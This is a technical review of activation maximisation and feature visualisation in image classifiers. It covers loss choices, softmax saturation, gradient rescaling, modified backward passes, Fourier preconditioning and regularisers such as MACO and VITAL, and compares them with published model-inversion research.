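In an attack's own loss, the same labels can be useful. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) points out that negative label smoothing keeps a gradient towards the class even at high confidence. The algebra shows why. If the target label is $1+a$ and the other $C-1$ classes share $-a$ equally, then as the probability approaches 1 the ascent direction becomes

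$$a\Big(\nabla z_c - \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{j\neq c}\nabla z_j\Big)$$

The gradient no longer vanishes, and with many classes it is close to the logit gradient. The paper also notes that some defences trap the attack in a poor solution before the target's probability is high, which softmax saturation near 1 cannot explain.

### A logit with a penalty on activations

Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2023), in *Re-thinking Model Inversion Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks*, had a different reason for using the logit. (This is not the Nguyen group that studied feature visualisation.) Like Simonyan and colleagues, they objected that the program can lower the other classes' scores instead, which does not bring the image closer to the target person's photographs. Their loss is

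$$L = -h \cdot w_c + \lambda \|h - h_{\text{ref}}\|^2$$

where $h$ is the list of activations in the layer before the logits, $w_c$ is the target class's weights, and $h \cdot w_c$ is its logit. Without the second term, the program could raise the logit simply by making all the activations larger. The reference $h_{\text{ref}}$ is a random draw from the range of activations that 5,000 public photographs produce.

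They substituted this loss in three existing attacks, which search through a generator in different ways. The accuracy figures again come from a separate classifier:

| Attack | Accuracy, cross-entropy | Accuracy, logit | FID, cross-entropy | FID, logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMI | 30.6% | 78.5% | 57.1 | 48.9 |
| KEDMI | 80.5% | 92.5% | 28.1 | 39.0 |
| VMI | 60.0% | 68.3% | 16.8 | 25.4 |

For KEDMI and VMI, accuracy improved but FID got worse. The separate classifier recognised more of the faces, even though their overall statistics were less like those of real photographs.

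Most of KEDMI's gain came from using the logit. Accuracy was 90.3 per cent with no penalty and rose to 92.5 per cent at the best penalty strength. A penalty ten times stronger reduced accuracy to 85.8 per cent but brought the images closer to the nearest real photographs of the person, as measured by the separate classifier's activations.

The argument for this loss is about the gradient's direction, but the experiment does not test direction alone. The GMI and KEDMI runs used stochastic gradient descent, which does not rescale a shrinking gradient as Adam does, so optimisation with cross-entropy would also have slowed as the probability rose. The poorer results with cross-entropy could be due to either the gradient's direction or this slowdown.

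### Where the comparison breaks down

An attack on a classifier succeeds when the classifier gives the wrong answer, whether or not a person can see why. Carlini and Wagner started from a completely black image and looked for the smallest change that would make the classifier label it as each digit. An earlier, weaker attack had produced recognisable shapes for 0, 2, 3 and 5, but theirs produced no recognisable digits. The stronger optimiser found smaller changes that were enough to get each label, and drawing a visible digit would have changed the image more than necessary. A loss that makes an attack more successful may therefore make a visualisation worse, unless a regulariser or a generator keeps the image readable.

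Model inversion has a goal closer to feature visualisation, but a high score can mislead there too. Struppek and colleagues show three generated faces that all score close to 1.0 for the same person but share none of that person's characteristic features. Their average scores fall to nearly zero when the images are randomly cropped and resized. Choosing the final images by this test raised accuracy from 80.46 to 93.95 per cent, nearly as large a gain as that from changing the loss. Struppek and colleagues also call for measures that involve human judgement, because the accuracy figures come from other networks.

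The two fields also treat a network's peculiarities differently. Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues found that 26.7 per cent of 1,500 reconstructed faces matched the intended person according to the target network but not according to a second network trained on the same people. They call this overfitting, and reduce it by optimising the image for several networks at once. Zhao and colleagues likewise count a pattern as a success only if another network responds to it. But for someone studying what one particular network has learned, a feature that no other network shares may be the most important thing in the picture, and a method that scores well on transfer could remove it.

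## What do modified gradients and other optimisers change?

A program can also keep the class probability as its objective and alter the gradient before adding it to the image. Some methods rescale the gradient, and only these counteract the shrinking softmax factor. Others deal with inactive units by replacing the derivatives of particular units, or with high-frequency patterns by changing how fast different patterns can grow.

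### Dividing the gradient by its size

The simplest change is to give every step the same size. The DeepDream tutorial published by TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, divides the gradient $g$ by the standard deviation of its entries:

$$g \leftarrow \frac{g}{\mathrm{std}(g) + 10^{-8}}$$

The small constant prevents division by zero. Linse, Barth and Martinetz (2024), in *Leaky ReLUs That Differ in Forward and Backward Pass Facilitate Activation Maximization*, divide by the gradient's length instead:

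$$x \leftarrow R\!\left(x + \mu\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is the step size and $R$ is an operation such as a slight blur. If the entries of $g$ average about zero, the length of $g$ is its standard deviation times the square root of the number of entries, so the two rules differ only by a constant multiple. For a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, that multiple is 388. Linse and colleagues used $\mu = 25$, which changes a typical value by about 0.064 on a scale from −1 to 1.

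The gradients of the probability, the log-probability and the log-odds all point in the direction $d$, so dividing each by its magnitude gives the same step. This removes both the slow start and the slow finish. But DeepDream maximises activations in hidden layers, which have no softmax, so its good results do not show that division fixes saturation.

The cancellation weakens as the gradient's standard deviation approaches the constant in TensorFlow's formula, $10^{-8}$. Suppose that $d$ has length 1 and spreads over all 150,528 values, so that its standard deviation is about 0.0026. With the log-probability as the objective, the gradient's standard deviation is $(1-p) \times 0.0026$, which falls to $10^{-8}$ at log-odds of about 12.5. The constant then halves the step, and beyond that point progress slows much as it does without division.

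Removing the constant would cause a different problem. Once rounding has removed the target's term from the gradient, all that remains are the tiny terms that suppress other classes. Dividing by the gradient's length would enlarge these to a full step, so the program would change the picture only to suppress those classes. Maximising the log-odds computed from the logits avoids both problems.

### Adam's memory

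For each coordinate, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient and a running average $v$ of its square, and moves the image by

$$\Delta x = \eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \varepsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, the hats mark a correction for the averages starting at zero, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant, often $10^{-8}$. If the gradient has had the same size for a long time, that size cancels. If it has recently shrunk, $\hat v$ still contains the larger gradients from earlier steps.

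With Adam's usual settings, the running average of squared gradients, $v$, covers roughly the last 1,000 steps, and $\sqrt{v}$ can shrink by at most 0.05 per cent per step. Near a probability of 1, if the log-odds rise by 0.1 per step, the gradient of the log-probability shrinks by nearly 10 per cent per step, which is too fast for Adam's rescaling to compensate.

The earlier simplified run from a probability of 0.001, with the same step size, shows the effect. For the log-probability, 1,000 steps give approximately:

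| Update rule | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ascent | 4.5 | 0.989 |
| Adam, usual settings | 5.7 | 0.997 |
| Division by the gradient's length | 93 in exact arithmetic | 1 after rounding |

Adam reaches only about 0.9994 after 2,560 steps. The slow start of the raw probability hinders it much less, because the growing gradient soon outweighs the earlier, smaller ones in Adam's running average.

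*Feature Visualization* reports informally that logits give better pictures than probabilities. Adam would have removed the slow start from the probability runs, but they could still have stalled as the probability neared 1. The finding is therefore weaker evidence for the direction explanation than it would be if Adam equalised gradient sizes throughout a run. Dividing the gradient by its length at each step would make a cleaner test, because it removes the difference in size without changing the direction.

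### Where the penalty enters

With a regulariser, the result depends on whether the program rescales the class gradient alone or the sum of the class gradient and the penalty's gradient. In the linear example, ascent on the log-probability with a penalty of strength 0.01 stopped at an image of length 3.4, and ascent on the log-odds at length 100. Dividing only the class gradient by its length gives

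$$\frac{(1-p)\,w}{\|(1-p)\,w\|} = w$$

The run then stops where $w = 0.01x$, at length 100, as it would if the log-odds were the objective.

Dividing the sum doesn't move the stopping point, because $(1-p)\,w - 0.01x$ is still zero at length 3.4. It points along $w$ at shorter lengths and against $w$ at longer ones. The program approaches the same faint image in steps of equal size, then jumps back and forth across it unless the steps get smaller. Adam also keeps the stopping point at 3.4 if it is given the gradient of the combined objective, as it is in most programs.

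In a deep network, normalising the class gradient alone also fixes the contrast. With an L2 penalty whose gradient is $\lambda x$, the image can settle only where

$$\frac{d}{\|d\|} = \lambda x$$

The left side has length 1, so the image must have length $1/\lambda$. The penalty's strength therefore sets the contrast directly, whichever class the researcher visualises. The equation is also the condition for an image that maximises the log-odds at a fixed norm, the constraint that Erhan and colleagues used in 2009.

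AdamW, a variant of Adam, applies an L2 penalty outside the gradient rescaling, but it can change the image's pattern as well as its contrast. When a pixel's gradient keeps the same sign and roughly the same size, Adam changes that pixel by about $\eta$ at each step, however small the gradient is. Pixels that hardly affect the class then change as fast as the most important ones. In the linear example, AdamW would settle near an image whose pixels all had the same magnitude, with only their signs determined by $w$.

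A blur or rotation applied to the image itself, as in Linse and colleagues' formula, comes after the division, so it counteracts a step of constant size. If the step shrank with $1-p$, repeated blurring would gradually erase what earlier steps had added to the image.

### Gradients through inactive units

Rescaling cannot help if the gradient is exactly zero. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs $\max(x, 0)$, so its derivative is zero for any negative input. If every unit between the image and the target is inactive for the starting image, the image never changes. ReLU6, a version that some compact networks use, also caps the output at 6, so its gradient is also zero above the cap.

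Lucid, the software library that accompanied *Feature Visualization*, gets round this with redirected gradients. *Source code for visual.redirect_relu*, a reimplementation for the PyTorch library, sets out the rules. The outputs stay the same, but the program can replace the backward signal. These are the signals that the replacement lets through, in terms of ascent:

| Input to the unit | Signal to raise the input | Signal to lower the input |
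|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Passes | Blocked |
| Between 0 and the cap | Passes | Passes |
| Above 6, for ReLU6 | Blocked | Passes |

An inactive unit can therefore receive a signal that would activate it, but not one that would push it further below zero. Likewise, a ReLU6 unit above its cap can receive a signal that would bring it back into range.

For each image, the program uses the redirected rule in a layer only if the ordinary gradient there is zero at every unit. Suppose a layer has three units with inputs of −2, −1 and −3, and the signals reaching them are 0.4, −0.2 and 0. The ordinary rule passes nothing, so the program uses the redirected rule, which passes 0.4, 0 and 0. If the layer also has a fourth unit that is active and has a signal of 0.01, the program uses the ordinary rule and passes only that 0.01. After the first 16 steps of a run, the program uses only the network's true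 gradient.

The PyTorch code looks for rectified units only among a network's outermost modules, so it misses those nested inside blocks, where a ResNet usually has most of them. It also misses units that the network calls as plain functions.

Redirection does not help when the softmax is saturated. The ordinary rule still applies while the class gradient is small but nonzero, and if rounding has reduced it to exactly zero, the replacement rule has no gradient to pass back.

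### A different slope in the backward pass

Linse and colleagues' own method, ProxyGrad, changes the derivatives throughout the run. The forward pass uses ordinary ReLUs, but in the backward pass an inactive unit multiplies the incoming gradient by a small slope $s$ instead of zero. A Leaky ReLU has the same derivative, but it also passes a fraction of each negative input forward, which changes the network's predictions.

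They devised the method because gradient ascent failed on simple functions whose best image is plain white. One such function gives each pixel value $x$ the score

$$L(x) + L(-0.2x)$$

where $L$ is a Leaky ReLU with a slope of 0.1 below zero. A white pixel, $x = 1$, scores 0.98, and a black one, $x = -1$, scores 0.10. For any negative $x$ the slope of the score is $0.1 - 0.2 = -0.1$. A pixel that starts slightly below zero therefore turns black, although white would score almost ten times higher. If the backward pass used a slope above 0.2, the same pixel would become lighter. Its score would drop from at most 0.10 to zero on the way, then climb to 0.98.

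Small slopes also make different patterns grow at different speeds. A pixel whose only path runs through one Leaky ReLU with a slope of 0.1 changes at a tenth of the full rate, and one whose path runs through two changes at a hundredth. Linse and colleagues suggest that these uneven speeds, along with zero gradients and local maxima, make modern networks harder to visualise than the small sigmoid networks of 2009, where runs from different starting points tended to give similar results.

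They tested ProxyGrad on the class outputs of ResNet18, starting from grey images with noise. Every step had the same length, so the gradient's direction had to account for any gain. Read off their graphs, the average activations were roughly:

| Run | Ordinary gradient | ProxyGrad |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps, no regulariser | 40 | 50 |
| 10 steps, slight blur and rotation | 30 | 40 |
| 500 steps, no regulariser | 300 | 330 |
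| 500 steps, slight blur and rotation | 100 | 130 |

Replacing the ReLUs with Leaky ReLUs in both the forward and backward passes gave lower activations than the unmodified network at every slope tested. This supports the decision to leave the forward pass unchanged.

Linse and colleagues also found the ProxyGrad pictures clearer and less noisy after 2,500 steps with a slope of 0.075, though they report no test with viewers. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues found no correlation between activation and recognisability, so higher activation is a poor substitute for such a test. A modified backward pass can also put content into a picture that has no evident connection with the class. At a slope of 0.3, for example, the class "poncho" produced something like animal faces. Linse and colleagues speculate that a group of units specialised in faces dominates the altered gradient.

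### Blurring the gradient

Preconditioning changes how fast different patterns can grow. A simple form blurs the gradient before each step:

$$x \leftarrow x + \epsilon\,B g$$

where $B$ is the blur. This is equivalent to ordinary ascent in other coordinates. Let the image be $x = Au$, where $A$ is an invertible linear transformation and the program adjusts $u$ instead of the pixels. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to $u$ is $A^{\top} g$. A step along it changes the image by $\epsilon A A^{\top} g$, which is the blurred step if $B = AA^{\top}$. Since $A$ is invertible, $A^{\top} g$ is zero only where $g$ is zero. The optima therefore stay where they were, while the path to them changes.

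Blurring the image has a different effect from blurring the gradient. The finest pattern the pixels can represent alternates from one pixel to the next, and a Gaussian blur with a width of one pixel multiplies it by about 0.007. Suppose the gradient raises this pattern by one unit per step. Blurring the whole image after each step leaves only about 0.007 units of the pattern, because each blur removes nearly all of what has built up. If the gradient is blurred instead, the pattern gains 0.007 units per step and reaches 7 after 1,000 steps, while a smooth pattern would reach about 1,000. With a width of two pixels, the multiplier drops to about $3 \times 10^{-9}$, so even with gradient blurring the finest pattern is absent in any practical run, although the optima have not moved.

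The early literature does not always distinguish blurring the gradient from blurring the image. *Feature Visualization* credits Audun Øygard with introducing gradient blurring in 2015. But the blur function in his code, which *deepdraw mixing classes* reproduces, is written for an image, and Mike Tyka, in *Class visualization with bilateral filters* (2016), describes Øygard's blurs as image regularisers. Øygard's pictures may therefore provide little evidence about preconditioning.

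A change of path matters more when the objective saturates. Suppose the log-odds are $0.6a + 0.8b$, where $a$ is the strength of a smooth pattern and $b$ that of a fine one. Both runs below stop at log-odds of 7, a probability of 0.999:

| Gradient | Smooth pattern | Fine pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4.2 | 5.6 |
| Fine part reduced to 1 per cent | 11.5 | 0.15 |

The two images score equally well on the classifier but look completely different. Adding an L2 penalty and running both optimisations to convergence would remove the difference, because the penalised problem has only one optimum. A deep network has many optima, so the preconditioner can also determine which one a run reaches.

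### Frequency bands, Fourier coordinates and colour

Laplacian-pyramid normalisation combines preconditioning with rescaling. It splits the gradient into bands, from coarse to fine detail, divides each band by its own size and adds the results:

$$g' = \sum_k \frac{g_k}{\mathrm{size}(g_k)}$$

The fine bands can no longer dominate just because their gradient is larger. The softmax factor also cancels, because it multiplies every band equally. Alexander Mordvintsev developed the method for DeepDream. The notes to his example code, reproduced in bapoczos's *deep-dream-tensorflow*, recommend it for "smooth and colorful visuals at low cost". They describe hidden channels, which the softmax factor does not affect.

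The images in *Feature Visualization* use Fourier coordinates, which describe a picture as a sum of waves of different frequencies. In photographs, slow waves are much stronger than fast ones. Olah and colleagues scale the coordinates so that all frequencies have equal energy. If $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform and $S$ the scaling, the image is

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(S u)$$

and a plain ascent step on $u$ changes it by $\epsilon\,\mathcal{F}^{-1}S^2\mathcal{F}g$. The scaling counts twice, once when the gradient passes back to $u$ and again when the change in $u$ becomes a change in the image. If $S$ falls in proportion to frequency, a wave twice as fast grows a quarter as quickly for the same gradient. Adam removes one of the two factors by evening out the steps in $u$, so the faster wave grows about half as quickly.

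Colours need a separate correction because the red, green and blue values of a photograph tend to rise and fall together. Olah and colleagues measured these correlations in the training images. They then found uncorrelated coordinates using a Cholesky decomposition, which writes the colour covariance matrix $C$ as $LL^{\top}$. A gradient step in these coordinates multiplies the colour gradient by $C$. If each pair of channels had a correlation of 0.9 and equal variance, overall brightness would change 28 times as fast as a shift from green to red. Vivid, unnatural colours therefore take longer to build up.

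The choice of coordinates also affects optimisers that use only the sign of the gradient. *Feature Visualization* compares directions of steepest ascent under different measures of distance. Decorrelated coordinates reduce high frequencies, while the L-infinity measure, which limits the largest change to any pixel, increases them. The L-infinity direction is the sign of the gradient, and Adam approximates it when gradients are steady. Running Adam directly on pixels may therefore strengthen the high-frequency noise that Adam in Fourier coordinates reduces.

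Olah and colleagues thought that images optimised in decorrelated coordinates looked much better and developed faster, but said that differences in settings made a fair comparison hard. They could not tell whether the coordinates only speed up the ascent or also lead it to different optima. Ordinary ascent kept improving when they increased the number of steps exponentially, which suggests that it was slow. But the coordinates also seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns when every other regulariser was off.

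An L2 penalty on $u$ instead of on the pixels would move the optima, because it penalises high frequencies more than low ones. MACO's rule of fixing the strength of each frequency also moves the optima.

| Modification | Fading softmax factor | Inactive units | High-frequency patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division by length or standard deviation | Cancels it, within numerical limits | No effect | No direct effect |
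| Adam | Cancels slow changes, lags behind fast ones | No effect | Depends on the coordinates |
| Redirected ReLU | No effect | Lets signals through in the first 16 steps | No direct effect |
| ProxyGrad | No effect without rescaling | Lets weakened signals through at every step | Less noise, judged by eye |
| Gradient blurring | No effect | No effect | Slows their growth |
| Laplacian-pyramid normalisation | Cancels it, within numerical limits | No effect | Evens out the bands |
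| Fourier and decorrelated-colour coordinates | No effect on their own | No effect | Slow their growth |

### Plateaus, saddle points and curvature

A saturated probability creates a plateau, a region where the objective is almost flat. The gradient is also close to zero near a saddle point, but there the objective rises in some directions and falls in others. Optimisers that use curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes, can move quickly through some flat regions.

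Newton's method is the basic example. It treats the objective as a quadratic surface and jumps to the point where that surface would be level. If we treat the log-odds as the only variable, the jump is $1/p$ for the log-probability and $1/(2p-1)$ for the raw probability:

| Probability | Change in log-odds, using $\log p$ | Change in log-odds, using $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | +1,000 | −1.002 |
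| 0.5 | +2 | Undefined |
| 0.99 | +1.01 | +1.02 |
| 0.9999 | +1.0001 | +1.0002 |

When the class probability is near 1, Newton's method does not stall with either the log-probability or the raw probability as the objective, because the curvature shrinks along with the gradient. At the start, it jumps far too far with the log-probability. With the raw probability, it moves away from the class, because the quadratic approximation has a minimum instead of a maximum when the probability is below 0.5. A practical version has to limit the size of each step and check its direction. With the log-odds as the objective, the curvature in this example is zero, so Newton's method cannot compute a step, but plain gradient ascent works well.

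Storing the full table of curvatures is another obstacle. For a 224 by 224 colour image, it has about 23 billion entries, which take up 91 gigabytes as 32-bit numbers. Approximate methods such as L-BFGS instead estimate the curvature from a few recent gradients.

Many networks would have little curvature. A convolutional network built from ReLUs and ordinary pooling is piecewise linear once its weights are frozen. The space of images divides into regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the pixels, so its curvature is zero. The log-odds and the log-probability are concave within a region, so any point inside it where their gradient is zero is a maximum, not a saddle. The raw probability has zero gradient at the same points as the log-odds.

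Saddle points from training are therefore a poor guide to image synthesis in these networks. Training changes the weights, which multiply one another across layers and so create smooth curvature, whereas visualisation changes only the input. The more likely obstacles are flat regions where all relevant units are inactive, and sharp ridges where two regions meet. On a ridge, the gradient can flip from side to side at each step while the image moves little along the ridge. Adam's running average $m$ helps because opposite gradients partly cancel. Ordinary saddle points can occur in vision transformers because their attention layers and smooth activation functions curve the logits.

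Little published evidence favours one optimiser over another for making images. Olah and colleagues used Adam with a step size of 0.05 and report no comparison with another optimiser. Linse and colleagues say they did not study different optimisers, but suggest that the strong influence of the starting image could explain why Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune succeeded by starting from cluster averages. On this view, a run with a good starting image can reach a better optimum, which a faster optimiser would not necessarily make possible.

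## What can regularisers and image constraints repair?

A regulariser acts on the image and does not enlarge the class gradient. If the softmax factor has shrunk to 0.0001, a regulariser leaves it there, and a strong one makes the image worse by removing contrast and detail that the class gradient no longer replaces. But many very different images can have a probability of 0.999, and a regulariser influences which of them a run reaches. It mostly has this influence before the output saturates, while the class gradient is still large enough to change the image.

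### Decay, blur, smoothing and random movement

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, treated regularisers as operations that the program applies after each ascent step:

$$x \leftarrow r\!\left(x + \eta\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial x}\right)$$

Here $a$ is the target's activation, $\eta$ is the step size and $r$ is an operation that makes the image slightly more regular. The class images came from maximising the logits of a network much like AlexNet, so softmax saturation did not affect the results.

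L2 decay shrinks every pixel value by the same small fraction, $r(x) = (1-\gamma)\,x$. The image settles where each step adds as much as the decay removes:

$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial x} = \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)\,\eta}\,x$$

This is the stopping condition for an L2 penalty. With $\gamma = 0.01$ and $\eta = 1$, the penalty's strength is about 0.01, the value that made the log-probability image faint in the earlier linear example. Halving the step size doubles that strength, so taking smaller steps also makes the image fainter. The penalty typically lowers contrast, and Yosinski and colleagues found that very strong decay made the optimisation fail.

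Gaussian blur targets high-frequency patterns. Each blur of width $\sigma$ multiplies a wave that repeats every $T$ pixels by

$$b = e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/T^2}$$

If the class gradient adds one unit of the wave per step, the wave stops growing at a height of $b/(1-b)$ units. Yosinski and colleagues' preferred setting was a blur one pixel wide every four steps, roughly equivalent to a blur half a pixel wide at every step. For that width, the formula gives:

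| Wave repeats every | Share left after one blur | Final height, full gradient | Final height, gradient at 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 pixels | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.004 |
| 8 pixels | 0.93 | 12 | 0.12 |
| 32 pixels | 0.995 | 207 | 2.1 |
| 128 pixels | 0.9997 | 3,320 | 33 |

The third column shows why blurring works against noise. The last column applies when the program maximises the log-probability and the probability has reached 0.99. Fine detail drops to its new level within a few steps, while coarse shapes take hundreds. If the probability falls as detail disappears, the class gradient recovers, and the run settles on a blurred image that is a compromise between the gradient and the blurring.

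Yosinski and colleagues offer a tentative explanation for the noise. In the first layer of their networks, the five edge filters with the lowest frequencies averaged an activation of 90, while the five with the highest frequencies averaged 5.4. Later units may need larger weights on the high-frequency filters to use both kinds of information. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the same weights, so it would exaggerate fine detail.

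Total variation also favours smoothness, but it treats edges differently. A common form adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$TV(x) = \sum_{i,j} |x_{i+1,j} - x_{i,j}| + |x_{i,j+1} - x_{i,j}|$$

Along one row of pixels, the total variation of a sudden jump from 0 to 1 is 1, and so is that of a gradual rise over ten pixels, so the penalty is no lower for soft edges than for sharp ones. Pixels that alternate between −0.1 and 0.1 over the same distance have a total variation of 2, although the pattern is barely visible. Penalising total variation therefore removes weak texture more readily than strong outlines, and too large a penalty produces flat patches of colour.

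Yosinski and colleagues also tried setting pixels to zero if they had small values or contributed little to the activation. This left the main object on an empty background, but removing too many pixels made the images harder to interpret. The researchers tested 300 random combinations of settings and chose four that complemented one another. These produced images with fine detail, broad shapes or sparse outlines, and the researchers could guess the class from a set of such images in nearly every case. They chose the settings by judging the images themselves, so the search is better evidence of what careful tuning can achieve than of which regulariser works best.

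In an earlier experiment, Nguyen and colleagues used similar operations while maximising the softmax probability. They added decay, a slight blur and the removal of the weakest 20 per cent of pixels to the AlexNet runs described earlier. They then lowered the step size and blurred a little more, which greatly increased the relative strength of the regularisers. This made some of the images clearer by changing their content, but it also lowered the network's confidence in them, and many classes never reached a probability of 99 per cent.

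Random transformations work differently, because they change the images at which the program computes the gradient. The program shifts, rotates, rescales or crops the image by a random amount $\tau$ before each forward pass, and so maximises an average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[a(\tau(x))\big]$$

Patterns that depend on exact pixel positions contribute little to this average. For example, if the target is linear and the image is shifted horizontally by up to 16 pixels either way, a pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel keeps only 1/33 of its effect.

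Transformations can also delay saturation. Suppose the target's probability is 0.9999 for nine in ten transformed versions of an image and 0.5 for the rest. The average softmax factor in the log-probability's gradient is then about 0.05, some 500 times larger than for the saturated versions alone. All of the useful gradient comes from the unsaturated versions. Struppek and colleagues, for example, report faces whose high scores collapsed under random cropping. Once the target's probability is close to 1 under every transformation, the gradient fades as before.

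Visualisations made with heavy random cropping repeat the same object many times. One reason may be that if the network receives only a quarter of the picture at a time, the best image has something typical of the class in every quarter.

### MACO

Simple regularisers and Fourier coordinates worked less well on newer networks. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* used the Fourier method from *Feature Visualization* to maximise all 1,000 class logits of a vision transformer. On average, the resulting images had much more energy in high frequencies than ImageNet photographs. Images from the older networks LeNet and VGG showed no such excess. Fourier coordinates only slow the growth of fine patterns, so a gradient that consistently favours these patterns can still build them up.

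Their own method, MACO, takes away this freedom. A Fourier transform describes each wave in a picture by its magnitude, or strength, and its phase, which sets where the crests fall. MACO fixes every magnitude at the average for real photographs and optimises only the phases. People recognise objects mainly from phase, which is why Fel and colleagues chose to leave it free. One run goes as follows:

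1. Compute the Fourier transform of many photographs and average the magnitude at each frequency. The result, $r$, serves for all later runs.
2. Combine $r$ with a set of phases $\varphi$ to make an image, $x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})$.
3. Add slight noise to the image, crop it at random, to about a quarter of its size on average, and resize the crop.
4. Run the result through the network and compute the gradient of the target with respect to the phases.
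5. Update the phases with NAdam, a variant of Adam, and repeat from step 2 for 256 steps.

For a class image, MACO's target is the logit, which has no softmax to saturate. Fel and colleagues did not test MACO with probabilities, but plain ascent would probably still stall, because the softmax factor multiplies the phase gradient just as it multiplies the pixel gradient. NAdam would partly compensate. The overall contrast would stay the same throughout, because MACO fixes the magnitudes, which by Parseval's theorem determine the sum of the squared pixel values. If the phases started at random, an early stall would leave cloudy noise with full contrast and the frequency spectrum of natural images.

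Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the Fourier method on 500 ImageNet classes and three networks. FlexiViT and ViT are vision transformers, and ResNetV2 is convolutional. The plausibility score measures distance from real images of the class inside the network, and lower is better, as it is for FID. The last two columns give the range of accuracy when six other classifiers labelled the images:

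| Network | Plausibility, MACO | Plausibility, Fourier | FID, MACO | FID, Fourier | Other classifiers, MACO | Other classifiers, Fourier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | 1,473 | 1,815 | 231 | 250 | 64–96% | 25–61% |
| ViT | 1,097 | 1,817 | 242 | 258 | 48–84% | 25–62% |
| ResNetV2 | 1,248 | 1,837 | 313 | 318 | 82–97% | 20–64% |

MACO did better on every measure, but it improved FID by only 2 to 8 per cent. Natural frequencies alone were evidently not enough to make the images resemble photographs.

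In a further test on FlexiViT, removing the random crops and noise raised MACO's average logit from 5.05 to 11.7 but worsened its FID from 208 to 325. Removing the Fourier method's own transformations produced the same trade-off. A regulariser that improves the image can therefore lower the quantity being maximised.

Fel and colleagues also recruited 191 people online and analysed the answers of 174. Each participant saw two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, and had to choose the copy that produced the higher class output. One group saw Fourier visualisations of the class as a guide. A second group saw whole MACO images, a third saw MACO images with a transparency mask that hid the areas the optimiser had changed least, and a control group saw no visualisations. The odds of a correct choice were about 2.5 times the control group's for participants who saw whole MACO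 images, and twice the control group's for those who saw masked ones. The difference between the two MACO groups was not statistically significant, nor was the Fourier group's advantage over the control group.

These results are better grounds for preferring MACO than the FID scores, because the task required people to use the images. However, Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative image may have to depart from a natural spectrum, particularly if it reveals a spurious feature. For example, a regular grid concentrates its energy in a few frequencies, which MACO cannot do because it gives every class the same average magnitudes.

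### VITAL

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer went further and constrained the network's activations as well as the image. Their method, VITAL, gives the synthetic image roughly the same distribution of activations as a set of reference photographs, using the ranking procedure described earlier. Its loss is

$$L = \sum_l \frac{1}{n_l}\sum_i \big(z_i^{(l)} - t_i^{(l)}\big)^2 + \alpha_{1}\,TV(x) + \alpha_{2}\,\|x\|_2$$

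where $z_i^{(l)}$ are the synthetic image's $n_l$ activations in layer $l$ and $t_i^{(l)}$ the reference values of the same rank in the same channel. Suppose an eye detector gives 5, 0, 4 and 5 at four positions in the synthetic image, and the sorted average for the photographs is 0, 0, 1 and 6. The loss then pushes one 5 up to 6, the other down to 1, and the 4 down to 0. One strong eye remains where there were three.

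The basic loss for a class image contains neither a logit nor a probability, so a saturated softmax cannot stall the optimisation. Inactive hidden units can still block the gradient.

For a hidden unit, Görgün and colleagues use the image patches that activate it most as references. Before matching, they also multiply each activation by a relevance score. They compute the score with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the target unit and estimates how much each earlier activation contributed to it. In one example, the target unit detects ears. Two channels in an earlier layer are active on the photograph, one at the ears and the other in the background, but only the first has high relevance, so the match largely ignores the background.

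The comparison covered all 1,000 ImageNet classes, with three runs for each, and used 50 reference photographs per class. CLIP again stood in for a human viewer. These are the percentages of images that the visualised network and CLIP assigned to the intended class:

| Network | Own network, MACO | Own network, VITAL | CLIP, MACO | CLIP, VITAL | CLIP, real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 29.4 | 99.9 | 12.9 | 66.6 | 69.1 |
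| ConvNeXt | 66.1 | 99.97 | 7.2 | 63.5 | 65.7 |
| DenseNet121 | 9.2 | 99.9 | 9.3 | 58.7 | 70.6 |
| ViT-L-16 | 44.3 | 99.8 | 3.9 | 68.2 | 64.8 |
| ViT-L-32 | 24.9 | 89.6 | 17.5 | 56.0 | 65.8 |

VITAL also had a far lower (better) FID than MACO and the Fourier method on every network. On ResNet50 the scores were 59, 361 and 422. DeepInversion scored 36, although CLIP recognised fewer than half as many of its images as of VITAL's. DeepInversion depends heavily on making many images together, and its CLIP accuracy fell from 29.9 to 4.7 per cent when it made one image at a time.

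The MACO figures are hard to reconcile with those of Fel and colleagues, who found that other classifiers recognised 82 to 97 per cent of MACO's ResNetV2 images. In the new comparison, ResNet50 failed to recognise most of the MACO images optimised for it. The two groups used different trained networks, image sizes and optimisers, and no one has isolated the cause of the discrepancy. The size of VITAL's advantage over MACO is therefore less certain than it appears from the table.

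Görgün and colleagues also ran a three-part user study with 58 volunteers, who rated images from 1 to 5 and wrote descriptions:

| Task | What participants did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Class images | Rated how well an image matched a given class name | VITAL received many more scores of 4 or 5 than MACO or DeepInversion |
| Hidden units | Rated how well an image matched photographs that activate the unit | VITAL received many more scores of 4 or 5 than MACO |
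| Free description | Described an image without seeing the class name | Descriptions of VITAL images came closest to the true class, by more than 0.2 in median text similarity |

The free descriptions are the strongest evidence, because participants had no hint of the answer. The setup of the hidden-unit rating task favours VITAL, because participants compared its images with the kind of photographs they were made to match.

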